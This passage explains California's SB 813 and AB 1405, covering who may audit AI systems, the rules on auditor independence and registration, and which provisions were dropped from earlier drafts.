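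The voluntary law, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers don't have to hire. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. These organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on a company it assesses or on that company's affiliates. Pacific AI would probably struggle to meet that criterion if it assessed John Snow Labs. Designated organisations must also report any funding changes relevant to their independence each year.

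AB 1405 is stricter. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements.

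An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final version mentions a ban only during the audit, so an auditor may be able to join the client soon after signing a favourable report.

Neither law appears to cover most testing of competence claims. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". Measuring how many risky clauses a contract-review tool finds is not such an audit. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a company such as Vals AI could keep ranking legal products in California without registering. It might have to register if a state law required health insurers to have certain controls on their AI and an insurer hired it to audit those controls.

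A domain tester might still apply for the voluntary designation, since SB 813 does not require applicants to perform legal compliance audits. But the designation concerns expertise in assessing risks, so it would not show that the tester can judge legal or medical work. A June 2026 draft discussed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) included a standard covering efficacy and reliability, which would have been closer to a claim of competence, but the final law does not include that standard.

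The legislature also dropped a legal benefit for developers. Under an early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing an injury claim would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a false certificate more valuable to a developer with an unsafe product, which could then have afforded a larger bribe. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence but does not have to treat it as conclusive.
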